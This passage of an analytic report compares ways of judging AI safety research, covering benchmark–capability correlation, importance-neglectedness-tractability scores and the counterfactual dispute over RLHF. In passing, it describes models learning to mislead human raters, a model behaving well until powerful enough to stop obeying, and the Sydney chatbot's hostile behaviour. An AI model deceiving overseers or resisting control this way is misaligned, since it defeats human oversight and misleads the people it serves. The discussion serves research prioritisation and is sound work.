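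They answer that researchers don't reliably keep to such rules. Early work on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later papers gradually stopped using them. They expect the same to happen with any popular benchmark where people can raise scores by making models more capable. This is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a reviewer of a particular paper can check whether the researchers kept the model fixed and reported what happened to its capabilities.

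This test matters most for scalable oversight. GPQA is intended to be difficult enough to allow realistic experiments on how people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment measures how much a method of supervision helps the person. A more capable model will get more of the questions right, but this doesn't show whether the person could have caught its mistakes. Ren and colleagues object that much research described as scalable oversight just tries to raise scores on mathematics and other questions. They may be right, but one has to read the papers to find out which ones this applies to.

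A low correlation between a safety benchmark and capability doesn't show that a paper reporting better scores on that benchmark reduces existential risk. A new defence against jailbreaks may work only on the attacks it was tested on, or may come with a training method that makes the model more capable.

For many papers there is no suitable benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. *Outlier Exposure* and *Neural Cleanse*, two of the five papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika used as examples for the x-risk sheet, address two of these omitted areas.

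## Scoring research areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability

Even when no suitable benchmark exists, a judge can ask whether a paper addresses a problem worth working on. More work on a problem should be valuable if the problem is serious, few people are working on it, and extra effort would bring progress. Researchers have scored whole areas of AI safety on these factors, but their scores differ widely, even for well-known areas such as robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs).

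### How the factors multiply

The factors have a precise form in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people who want their careers to do a lot of good. Each factor is a ratio, and the units cancel when one multiplies them:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

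The first ratio is the problem's importance, the second its tractability and the third its neglectedness. Neglectedness raises the result because one extra person is a larger percentage increase in a small field.

Suppose that completely solving a problem would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, and that doubling the effort would solve 5% of it. If 200 people already work on the problem, one more person increases the effort by 0.5%. That person lowers the probability by 1 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 percentage points, or one chance in 400,000. If 2,000 people were already working on it, the figure would be one in four million.

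The calculation goes wrong if its estimates describe different problems. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough calculations of this kind, warns that people sometimes estimate importance for a broad problem and neglectedness for a narrow one. For example, someone might estimate the importance of preventing all deception by AI, but count only the people building one type of deception detector. Work on that detector would then look both vital and neglected.

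The formula also encourages people to assume that each extra person achieves less than the one before. This is often true, because researchers tend to solve the easier parts of a problem first. It may be false where work has high set-up costs. The first million dollars spent on protecting a data centre from a hostile government might achieve almost nothing, and the hundredth a great deal. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* concedes that the three factors aren't independent, but replies that people rarely know how returns change as a field grows, so judging the value of the next step is often the best they can do. That seems fair for an individual choosing a project, but is less convincing for a government or large funder, which could pay the set-up costs.

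### Critch's scores for ten areas

Andrew Critch, who wrote the ARCHES report with Krueger, later wrote *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), which scores ten existing research areas for people thinking of changing fields. He called the scores, which are out of ten, "entirely subjective" and said he had deferred to almost nobody.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
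|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: holding people responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice: algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations: the theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
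| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness: coping with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning: learning what people want | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Helpfulness is Critch's estimate of how much new work in an area would reduce existential risk, given how people are likely to use that work. Educational value is how much a researcher would learn about existential risk by studying the area. Critch does not score tractability or multiply the scores together.

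The ranking follows from Critch's unusual view that most of the existential risk will come from many AI systems interacting with one another and with human institutions, even if each system does what its owner wants. He therefore favours research that makes AI easier to govern. A company can dismiss a proposed rule as technically impossible if the methods for complying with it are ten years away, but not as easily if researchers have already published them. On this view, interpretability could help rival companies and countries check each other's systems and agree on treaties, and fairness research could discourage small groups from taking risks on everyone's behalf.

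Robustness gets one out of ten because Critch thinks companies will mostly use it to release products sooner. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that this assumes companies wait for a fixed level of reliability and then release. If they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, some of the progress on reliability would make products safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that one can treat it as the only factor.

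The disagreement depends on how companies decide when to release a model, and neither of them offered evidence about this. Christiano's model seems more realistic, since companies do release products with known faults when the benefits are large enough. But if most of the progress still went into releasing models earlier, a score of one would need only a small correction.

A low score for helpfulness can also mean either that an area does very little or that it helps a lot and harms almost as much. One reader was surprised by the three for agent foundations, because Critch describes the area as key to AI safety but open to misuse. The difference matters for a paper because its authors may be able to steer it towards the helpful uses.

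### Hendrycks and Mazeika's twelve problems

The guide that introduced the x-risk sheet also contains a table that rates twelve research problems from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the ratings rough estimates that are likely to change. This report adds the last column below, which multiplies the three ratings.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
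|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Power aversion: AI that avoids gaining power | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Machine learning for better political decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Value clarification: AI that does moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
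| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Nine of the twelve problems get the top mark for importance and none gets the lowest, which is unsurprising because Hendrycks and Mazeika selected them for their relevance to existential risk. With marks this similar, importance barely affects the order, and transparency comes last despite its top mark.

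The paper's appendix rates a problem as more important if it affects many of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Elsewhere, it matches the problems to eight such dangers. Adversarial robustness is listed under one danger and gets three dots for importance, while machine learning for political decisions is listed under two and gets two dots. The matching may be incomplete, and one problem could matter more for a single danger than another does for several. Still, a reader couldn't work out the ratings from the stated criterion.

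The products also count three dots as three times one dot, though real differences can be far larger. 80,000 Hours suggests that doubling the resources might solve 10% to 100% of a problem where progress is easy, but only 1% of one where it is slow. If one problem had 20 researchers and another had 2,000, their neglectedness would differ by a factor of 100 under the formula, but by at most a factor of three in dots. The products therefore help show which factors determine the ranking, but not how much better one problem is than another.

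Hendrycks and Mazeika treat measurable benchmarks, and progress on them, as signs of tractability. These are sensible signs, but Ren and colleagues later found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A problem could therefore look tractable because models are getting larger, even if safety researchers are contributing little.

### A survey of 53 experts

Instead of relying on one or two people's judgment, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

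- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They excluded 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, leaving 76. These were the top five, with the number of ratings in brackets.

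| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling: forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
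| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

One more answer could have moved emergence and scaling out of first place. At least one person rated the area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had answered "neutral" on importance, the area's average would have been 4.5 and it would have dropped to joint fourth. More than a third of the 76 areas had only three or four importance ratings.

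The broader pattern is more stable than the exact order. O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 areas as evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while general theory of deep learning is at the bottom. But the question about tractability makes this result more likely, because two years is a short time for theory, and a project that builds a test will usually have something measurable by the end.

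Some areas scored much higher for importance than for tractability. Access control, which includes limiting who can access a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, longer programmes for such areas. A survey that asked about spending $100 million over five years might have produced a different ranking.

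They also measured how much respondents disagreed, using the variance of the ratings, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer. Respondents agreed most on detecting hidden capabilities, which 16 people rated, with an average variance of 0.29 across the two questions. Next came multi-agent security, validating interpretability methods, evaluation methods and agent monitoring. All five are in the top 15 for promise. Some agreement is expected near the top of the scale, because an average close to 5 leaves little room for the ratings to vary.

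The strongest disagreement was about building AI systems whose safety can be proved. Twelve people rated the area's importance, and the variance of 2.63 means that seven or eight must have strongly agreed that it was important, while three or four disagreed, even though the average of 3.92 looks like mild approval. Four of the ten most disputed areas concern the security of hardware and data centres.

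Checking whether interpretability methods work was among the areas whose value respondents agreed on most, but feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network and what they do, had the second-highest variance of all. An average score for interpretability as a whole would therefore mislead a funder, whether it was high or low.

### Why the scores differ

The three scorings divide research differently, so the matches in this table are approximate. The survey figures are promise scores and ranks out of 76.

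| Topic | 2020 post | 2022 table | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness: helpfulness 1/10, neglect 3/10 | Adversarial robustness: importance 3, neglectedness 1, tractability 2 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations: 9.75 (65th) |
| Interpretability | Helpfulness 8/10, neglect 6/10 | Transparency: importance 3, neglectedness 1, tractability 1 | Validating and applying methods: 17.50 (13th); feature and circuit analysis: 10.86 (60th) |
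| Interacting AI systems | Multi-agent reinforcement learning: helpfulness 2/10, neglect 4/10 | Cooperative AI: importance 3, neglectedness 3, tractability 1 | Multi-agent security: 18.29 (8th) |
| Human preferences and values | Preference learning: helpfulness 1/10, neglect 1/10 | Moral decision-making: importance 3, neglectedness 3, tractability 2 | Better ways to elicit people's preferences: 13.20 (43rd) |
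| Accountability | Helpfulness 8/10, neglect 7/10 | Not listed | Too few ratings |

Much of the gap between the robustness scores comes from different definitions. Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as the risk reduced if researchers make substantial progress, and they deal with side effects on capability separately. The survey's definition assumes that someone solves the problem and implements the solution. Critch's helpfulness score includes the ways companies will probably use the results. Raters using these different definitions could agree about what robustness research will achieve and still give it very different scores.

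Researchers who score these areas also have different threat models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, argues for work on robustness because most plans for aligning an advanced AI rely on other AI systems to help train or check it. If those helpers are easy to fool, the plans may fail. Much like Hendrycks and Mazeika, FAR AI considers the area well studied and only low to medium in tractability, but it recommends more work on it. Combining the factors mechanically would probably rank it low. If Critch is right that the main danger comes from interactions between systems that obey their owners, making the helpers harder to fool does little to prevent it.

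On interpretability, Critch agrees with Hendrycks and Mazeika about importance but seems to disagree about neglectedness. The two years between their assessments may explain part of the disagreement, but their definitions probably explain more. Critch measures how much technical progress an area still needs, while Hendrycks and Mazeika measure how little people have explored it. A crowded area that makes slow progress is therefore neglected under Critch's definition but not under theirs. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe transparency roughly this way, giving it one dot each for neglectedness and tractability.

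Critch and the survey scored different kinds of research on interacting AI systems, so the gap between their scores may not reflect a disagreement. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning two out of ten because companies could use it to deploy fleets of AI systems that interact too quickly for people to supervise. The survey's respondents gave high scores to research on the dangers of such systems, which is close to what Critch worries about.

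The survey can't be used to check Critch's more surprising recommendations, because all its areas under fairness and accountability received too few ratings to be scored. The same is true of tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for preventing concentrations of power.

### What the survey's design leaves out

The survey's threshold for harm is far below extinction. A respondent who thought an area could prevent one accident with 150 deaths, and nothing worse, could reasonably give the same answer, "strongly agree", as one who thought it would prevent human extinction. O'Brien and colleagues chose concrete thresholds so that experts from different backgrounds could answer. Respondents saw the title "AI Assurance and Reliability Research Priorities Survey", although the version of *Expert Survey* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 calls the subject "AI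 Safety & Security". The results are better evidence about catastrophic risk, at a low threshold, than about existential risk.

Respondents did not rate neglectedness, but their tractability ratings should partly account for it because the question was about a fixed sum of money. In the 80,000 Hours formula, progress per extra dollar is tractability multiplied by neglectedness, so an expert should already have given a lower rating to a field where $10 million would make little difference. But this works only if respondents knew how much others were spending, and the question did not prompt them to consider it.

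O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dangerous-capability evaluations have too little funding. Of the 31 respondents who favoured evaluations and related work, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented people. They may well be right, but researchers in most fields would like more money, and the survey did not compare spending between areas.

A larger difficulty is that each area had a different panel of judges. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area, and respondents then picked the categories closest to their expertise. People who have spent years on a problem usually think it matters, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

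At least some respondents were willing to be critical of a field they had chosen. The three who rated research on how neural networks learn during training gave it an average of 2 for importance. But the design still makes comparisons between areas unreliable. All six areas in the multi-agent category finished in the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues interpret as growing concern about multi-agent systems. At most seven people rated any of these areas, and they were probably much the same people each time, so their enthusiasm could explain the whole result.

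For the same reason, it is not very informative that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions, though O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders. The result would be more persuasive if respondents had rated randomly selected areas, including some they had no stake in.

### How quickly neglectedness changes

An area becomes less neglected whenever a funder or a large laboratory takes an interest, even if its importance stays the same for years. Critch's average neglect score fell from 6.5 for 2015 to 4.6 for 2020, and he forecast 2.8 for 2030. The score for fairness fell from 7 to 3 between 2015 and 2020. Multiplying Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect puts interpretability second of the ten areas in 2020 but joint fifth in 2030, although its helpfulness score is the same in both years. Critch expected companies to take over much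 of the work on interpretability because they would need it to develop their products.

In 2025, many groups were already working on the areas ranked highest in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues report that leading AI companies, specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in the US and UK were all developing tests for dangerous capabilities. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. It had also invited proposals for a further $40 million across 21 topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. It would be hard to call these areas unexplored, though they may still have lacked resources.

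The number of responses per topic also roughly indicates where researchers were concentrated. O'Brien and colleagues invited similar numbers of people for each category, then contacted 45 more for the categories with few replies. Even so, 16 people rated the detection of hidden capabilities, while whole categories such as privacy and accountability had too few ratings to score. Accountability researchers might be less inclined to answer a survey about severe harm, so a count of papers or staff by topic would be better evidence.

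A busy area can still contain neglected problems. In 2026, most people would probably have called evaluation as a whole crowded, but almost none of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed looked for unanticipated dangers. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that people should judge the neglectedness of particular solutions, because effective solutions to a popular problem may still get little attention. This is good advice if they also judge the importance of each particular solution, since a narrow solution usually addresses only part of the problem.

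The survey closed in March 2025. Two months later, O'Brien and colleagues noted in their report that reasoning models had already raised new challenges. Respondents had also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list. A neglectedness rating should therefore include a date, and anyone choosing a project should consider what the field will look like when the project ends.

### From an area to a paper

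An area's score describes the expected value of more work in it, but individual papers can be much better or worse. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* quotes a warning that highly ranked causes contain many ineffective ways of doing good, and that excellent opportunities may exist outside them. The essay describes the method as first comparing problems and then comparing ways of working on the most promising ones, so giving a paper its area's score skips the second step.

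In the post, Critch gives robustness one of the two lowest scores for helpfulness, but lists a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations as highly valuable for existential safety. Critch admits that the paper only loosely belongs to the area, and it had eight citations at the time. A funder who rejected every robustness paper because of the area's score would have rejected this one.

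It is also often unclear which area a paper belongs to. The imaginary deception detector, which relies on a model's internal workings, could count in Hendrycks and Mazeika's table as transparency, which has the lowest product, or as honest AI, which is tied for the highest. In the survey it could belong to tests for deception (ranked 3rd), eliciting latent knowledge (39th), or feature and circuit analysis (60th). Its experiments and its effect on risk would be the same whichever area it was assigned to.

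Some of this variation is deliberate. Hendrycks explained in notes on an earlier paper that he and his co-authors had focused on narrower problems, such as making models honest, instead of calling broadly for interpretability, because the narrower ones were more tractable and neglected. That is a sensible way to direct research, but it gives authors a reason to describe their work using whichever label scores best, and a judge who relies on area scores would reward them for it.

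Area scores are most useful before the research begins, when nobody knows what a project will find. Once a paper exists, its area's tractability matters much less, because a judge can look at the actual progress. A real advance should not lose marks because the problem was hard. Importance still matters, but the judge also has to ask how much of the problem the paper solves. Neglectedness remains relevant mainly as a clue to whether someone else would soon have published the same result.

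## Counterfactual impact and the dispute over human-feedback training

If another group would have published a paper's result eighteen months later, the paper deserves credit only for what its method does in those eighteen months, because any later effects would have happened anyway. Likewise, a gain in capabilities counts against a paper only for the time until someone else would have produced it.

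### Years of safety against years of acceleration

A simple model puts both effects in the same units:

net value = b × T − h × A

Here b is how much existential risk falls for each year the safety result arrives early, and T is how many years earlier the paper makes it arrive. The harm from each year of acceleration in capabilities is h, and the paper causes A years of acceleration.

Suppose b is 0.02 percentage points, T is 1.5 years, h is 0.1 percentage points and A is 0.2 years. The paper lowers the risk slightly:

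0.02 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01 percentage points

If A is 0.4 years, the harm doubles to 0.04 and the net value is −0.01. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small change in A can reverse the verdict. Two judges whose estimates of the acceleration differ by ten weeks, and who agree about everything else, would disagree about whether the paper should exist. With these values of b and h, the paper's net value is positive only if it brings the safety result forward by more than five times as long as it brings capabilities forward.

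### Replaceability and the value of being early

T can be well above zero even when somebody else could have done the work. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, so the choice saved fewer than 100 lives, but it could still have saved 50. The hospital might have found nobody at that salary, or the next candidate might have been worse. That candidate is also now free to do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised for presenting replaceability too simply in its early years, which may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

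The same reasoning applies to research. A rival team might have published a weaker version of the work, or the same work much later, and a team that no longer needs to solve the problem can start on the next one. The argument also applies to authors who excuse a capability gain by saying that someone else would have produced it, because even half of a large harm is a large harm.

The value of an early result depends on what people can do with it in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay that early work on existential risk suffers from "nearsightedness", because researchers may choose the wrong problem while the danger is still far away, or solve with great effort what later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. At the time, the median expert in one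 survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so there seemed to be decades left.

Ord saw more value in early work that increases the amount of later work. An hour spent recruiting people to a new field might lead to a hundred hours of research. Early technical papers can have the same effect if they make the subject respectable enough for other academics to work on. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

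In the model, the benefit of building a field comes from all the later results it brings forward. A paper that brought ten equally valuable results forward by eight weeks each would have about as much benefit as one that brought one such result forward by a year and a half. But people who join a field because of a safety paper may later advance capabilities, so A also has to include that work.

### Why Christiano worked on human feedback

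In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This makes models more polite, less likely to produce offensive text, and more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard modelling users' preferences as advancing capabilities.

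Paul Christiano, who led early work on human-feedback training at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against people who thought it had done more harm than good. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate a model's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to cause problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and because a model could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop obeying. He wanted to work on those problems, but before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

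His team's first project, in 2017, was more successful than he had expected. He hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but a team started by his colleague Geoffrey Irving completed the first one in 2019. A follow-up paper brought the method close to usable in products.

Christiano argues that work on RLHF helped later safety research, partly by giving researchers practice in training models to learn from an expensive evaluator. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also require this. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that worry him, such as a model that learns to mislead the people rating it. Without a working version of RLHF, researchers could only argue about whether those failures would occur.

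He is less sure that the work had to happen so early. He finds it the most compelling argument against its impact that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF. In the model, T might have been several years, with b close to zero for most of them.

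### How much it sped up AI

In a footnote, Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He guesses that he was among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten.

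His main argument is that OpenAI developed RLHF when it had little commercial value, and that by the time it became valuable, many people would have developed it or found something about as good. Safety researchers therefore got the method early, but it began to affect products only when others were about to produce it anyway. If he is right, T can be large while A is small.

One commenter replied that this made the work either neutral or harmful, because Christiano had achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and had advanced capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in science and engineering, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

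The model supports his answer. Suppose RLHF made capabilities progress 10% faster during the period T in which the world had it early. Then A is 0.1 × T, and with the earlier values of b and h the net value is T × (0.02 − 0.01), which is positive whether T is six months or six years. If RLHF made progress 30% faster, the net value would be T × (0.02 − 0.03), which is negative for any T. When a method's benefits and harms arrive together, replaceability changes the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad.

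ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made the harm look larger. According to a UBS estimate reported by Reuters, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. A second commenter attributed most of this success to RLHF and thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this implausible at first, partly because many other things had influenced investment in AI. But the commenter was counting all spending on AI, which they put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that.

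Christiano and the commenter still disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter put the delay closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because they expected much of the new money to go directly into building human-level AI and thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. The table applies the model to these estimates, using the values of b, T and h from the invented example.

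| Cause of the acceleration | Whose estimate | A | Net value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days | About +0.03 |
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | +0.028 to +0.022 |
| ChatGPT's release | Commenter | 8 to 16 weeks | +0.015 to −0.001 |

Only the commenter's highest estimate makes the result negative. But if h were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the commenter's whole range would be at or below zero, while Christiano's would stay positive. They also disagreed about h. The commenter worried that Microsoft and Google were now racing each other and would be less careful than the laboratories already in the lead. Christiano thought losing a week mattered less in 2018, when few people were using the time to reduce risk. He also argued that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would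 have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed, cancelling most of the delay.

The last argument is the hardest to assess. Investors would plausibly have noticed a capable model sooner or later, but whether they would have made up the lost time depends on how quickly companies can build data centres and hire people. Christiano gives no estimate of that.

### When the threat model changes the answer

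Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, objects on broader grounds. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he describes practical alignment work as "extremely accelerationist". He thinks newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things. In his view, alignment made the product attractive to customers, investors and governments. He admired Christiano's essay but thought it only partly acknowledged this effect.

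Nielsen (2025) adds an argument about b in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the basic danger is that very capable AI will help people find cheap ways to cause mass destruction, whether or not the AI obeys its owners. Other developers can remove the safeguards or build systems without them. If he is right, making one company's model well behaved does little to reduce the risk, so even a small acceleration outweighs the benefit. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere.

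This is a serious objection, but it doesn't refute Christiano's estimate for his own work. Nielsen is mostly asking what RLHF and later alignment methods have done in total. Christiano is asking what would have happened if he had worked on something else and other people could still have invented RLHF. The total effect could be very large even if his share was a few days. Christiano's figure is the one needed to judge a single paper, while a funder deciding whether to support all practical alignment work needs something like Nielsen's.

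Nielsen also said in 2023 that he was "genuinely torn" about whether to do practical alignment work. People who avoid it may give up the best chance of learning how to make AI safe, because experiments on real systems show researchers when they are wrong.

### What evidence could settle it

The first step in estimating A is to find out how much better RLHF made the product than the next best method would have. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 seemed a natural comparison, because OpenAI trained the first to imitate answers that people rated highly and the second by reinforcement learning with a learned reward. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was easy to access, worked as a conversational assistant and came out when the public hadn't noticed how good language models already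 were.

The comparison has two problems. OpenAI said that different models might have different training data, which could also explain why the second model was better. People had also rated the first model's training examples, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement-learning step. Both models used human feedback if the term includes all training on people's ratings.

Tests of average quality may also miss what made RLHF commercially valuable. The commenter who made the $10 billion estimate argued that RLHF was much better at stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had ruined earlier products. They cited the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, in early 2023. Sydney had apparently been trained without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and pointed out that it repeated itself in ways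 that two weaker models without RLHF did not. It could also search the web, which gave users extra ways to manipulate it.

A better experiment would start with one base model and spend the same amount on tuning two copies, one with RLHF and one with the best alternative. Researchers could then compare how many users each copy retained and how often it produced output embarrassing enough to delay a launch. This would measure RLHF's effect on the product, but researchers would still have to guess how much extra investment followed and how many weeks that investment saved.

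The most useful evidence for T would be when teams unconnected to Christiano started similar work for commercial reasons. The commenter said no capabilities-focused lab had its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff overlapped with OpenAI's. Christiano replied that even without his own work, John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. The commenter didn't count Schulman as independent, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have been persuaded not to do it. Even an unconnected team would be imperfect evidence if it started after OpenAI's 2017 paper, since it could have read the paper. Internal plans from before the paper would be more informative.

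The commenter also remembered safety researchers arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano said he had always expected someone to do it eventually. Whoever is right about the conversations, a judge should be suspicious if a paper's defenders claim its benefits on the grounds that nobody else would have done the work, but excuse its harms by saying others would have done it anyway.

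### Research that AI could soon do

By 2026, if a paper had not been written, an AI system would often have produced the same result a little later. If the paper in the first example brought its result forward by six months instead of eighteen, its benefit would fall from 0.03 to 0.01 percentage points. With A still at 0.2 years, the net value would change from +0.01 to −0.01.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and preserved the model's capabilities. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit with longer conversations. RLHF is the same broad kind of research, in which people change how a model is trained and then measure its behaviour. Anyone proposing a new method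 of this kind should now assume a much smaller T than Christiano could in 2017.

*Which questions can't we punt?* considers research on AI strategy, which covers how governments and companies should handle the arrival of advanced AI. It argues that AI will eventually provide so much research capacity that today's work could become orders of magnitude less valuable, unless that work helps before then or makes the AI assistance arrive sooner or work better. It concludes that researchers should prioritize decisions that people must make early, even if later questions are more important.

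A reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* agreed with its direction but treated the chance that AI will do the work in time as a discount on the value of doing it now. If that chance is 50%, the expected value falls by half. At 90% it falls by a factor of ten, though the reader thought few topics would reach that. One project is often more than twice as good as another for a particular researcher, so an excellent idea about a later problem can still be the best choice. The discount may even be too large, because it leaves out the value of having the result sooner.

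The timing also depends on which research AI automates first. Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that useful automation of safety research may come too late, after AI has already begun to speed up its own development. If so, safety work that still depends on slow and scarce human researchers could fall badly behind. A paper that helps automate safety research a few months sooner might then be worth more than its direct results suggest, because it would bring many other results forward when b is highest. But tools that automate safety research may also automate capabilities research, so A could be large as well.

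Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, separates procedures that people have already designed from research in which the AI must also come up with the ideas. He thought AI could already take over many of the procedures, but doubted that the models of the time could do the research. Anthropic's results suggest that models were beginning to be able to do such research by the following year, at least where a test can show whether an idea worked.

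David Demitri Africa recommends that funders stop paying for people whose main job is to carry out experiments, and invest in researchers who are good at choosing directions and in the infrastructure they need. He predicts how soon AI will take over a task partly by how easily someone can check the output. His advice makes sense for experiments with clear measures of success, but completely cutting the jobs of people who run other experiments seems risky. People often learn to choose good experiments by running bad ones, and a forecast about automation could be wrong by a year or two.

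Readers of *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* were more worried about leaving theoretical questions to AI, because mistakes in theory are hard to detect. One warned that developers who automated the experiments but not the theory might let AI start improving itself without a sound reason to expect it to stay safe. Methods for checking an AI's safety research are perhaps the clearest case of work that people can't postpone, because they need those methods before they can rely on the AI's results, including results about how to check its work.

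## How funders write relevance into calls for proposals

Many funders publish a call for proposals, which describes the research they want to fund and what applicants have to show. Researchers who need a grant usually find out what a funder wants before they design a project. Unlike an x-risk sheet in a paper's appendix, a call can therefore influence research before it starts.

### The 2025 call for technical safety research

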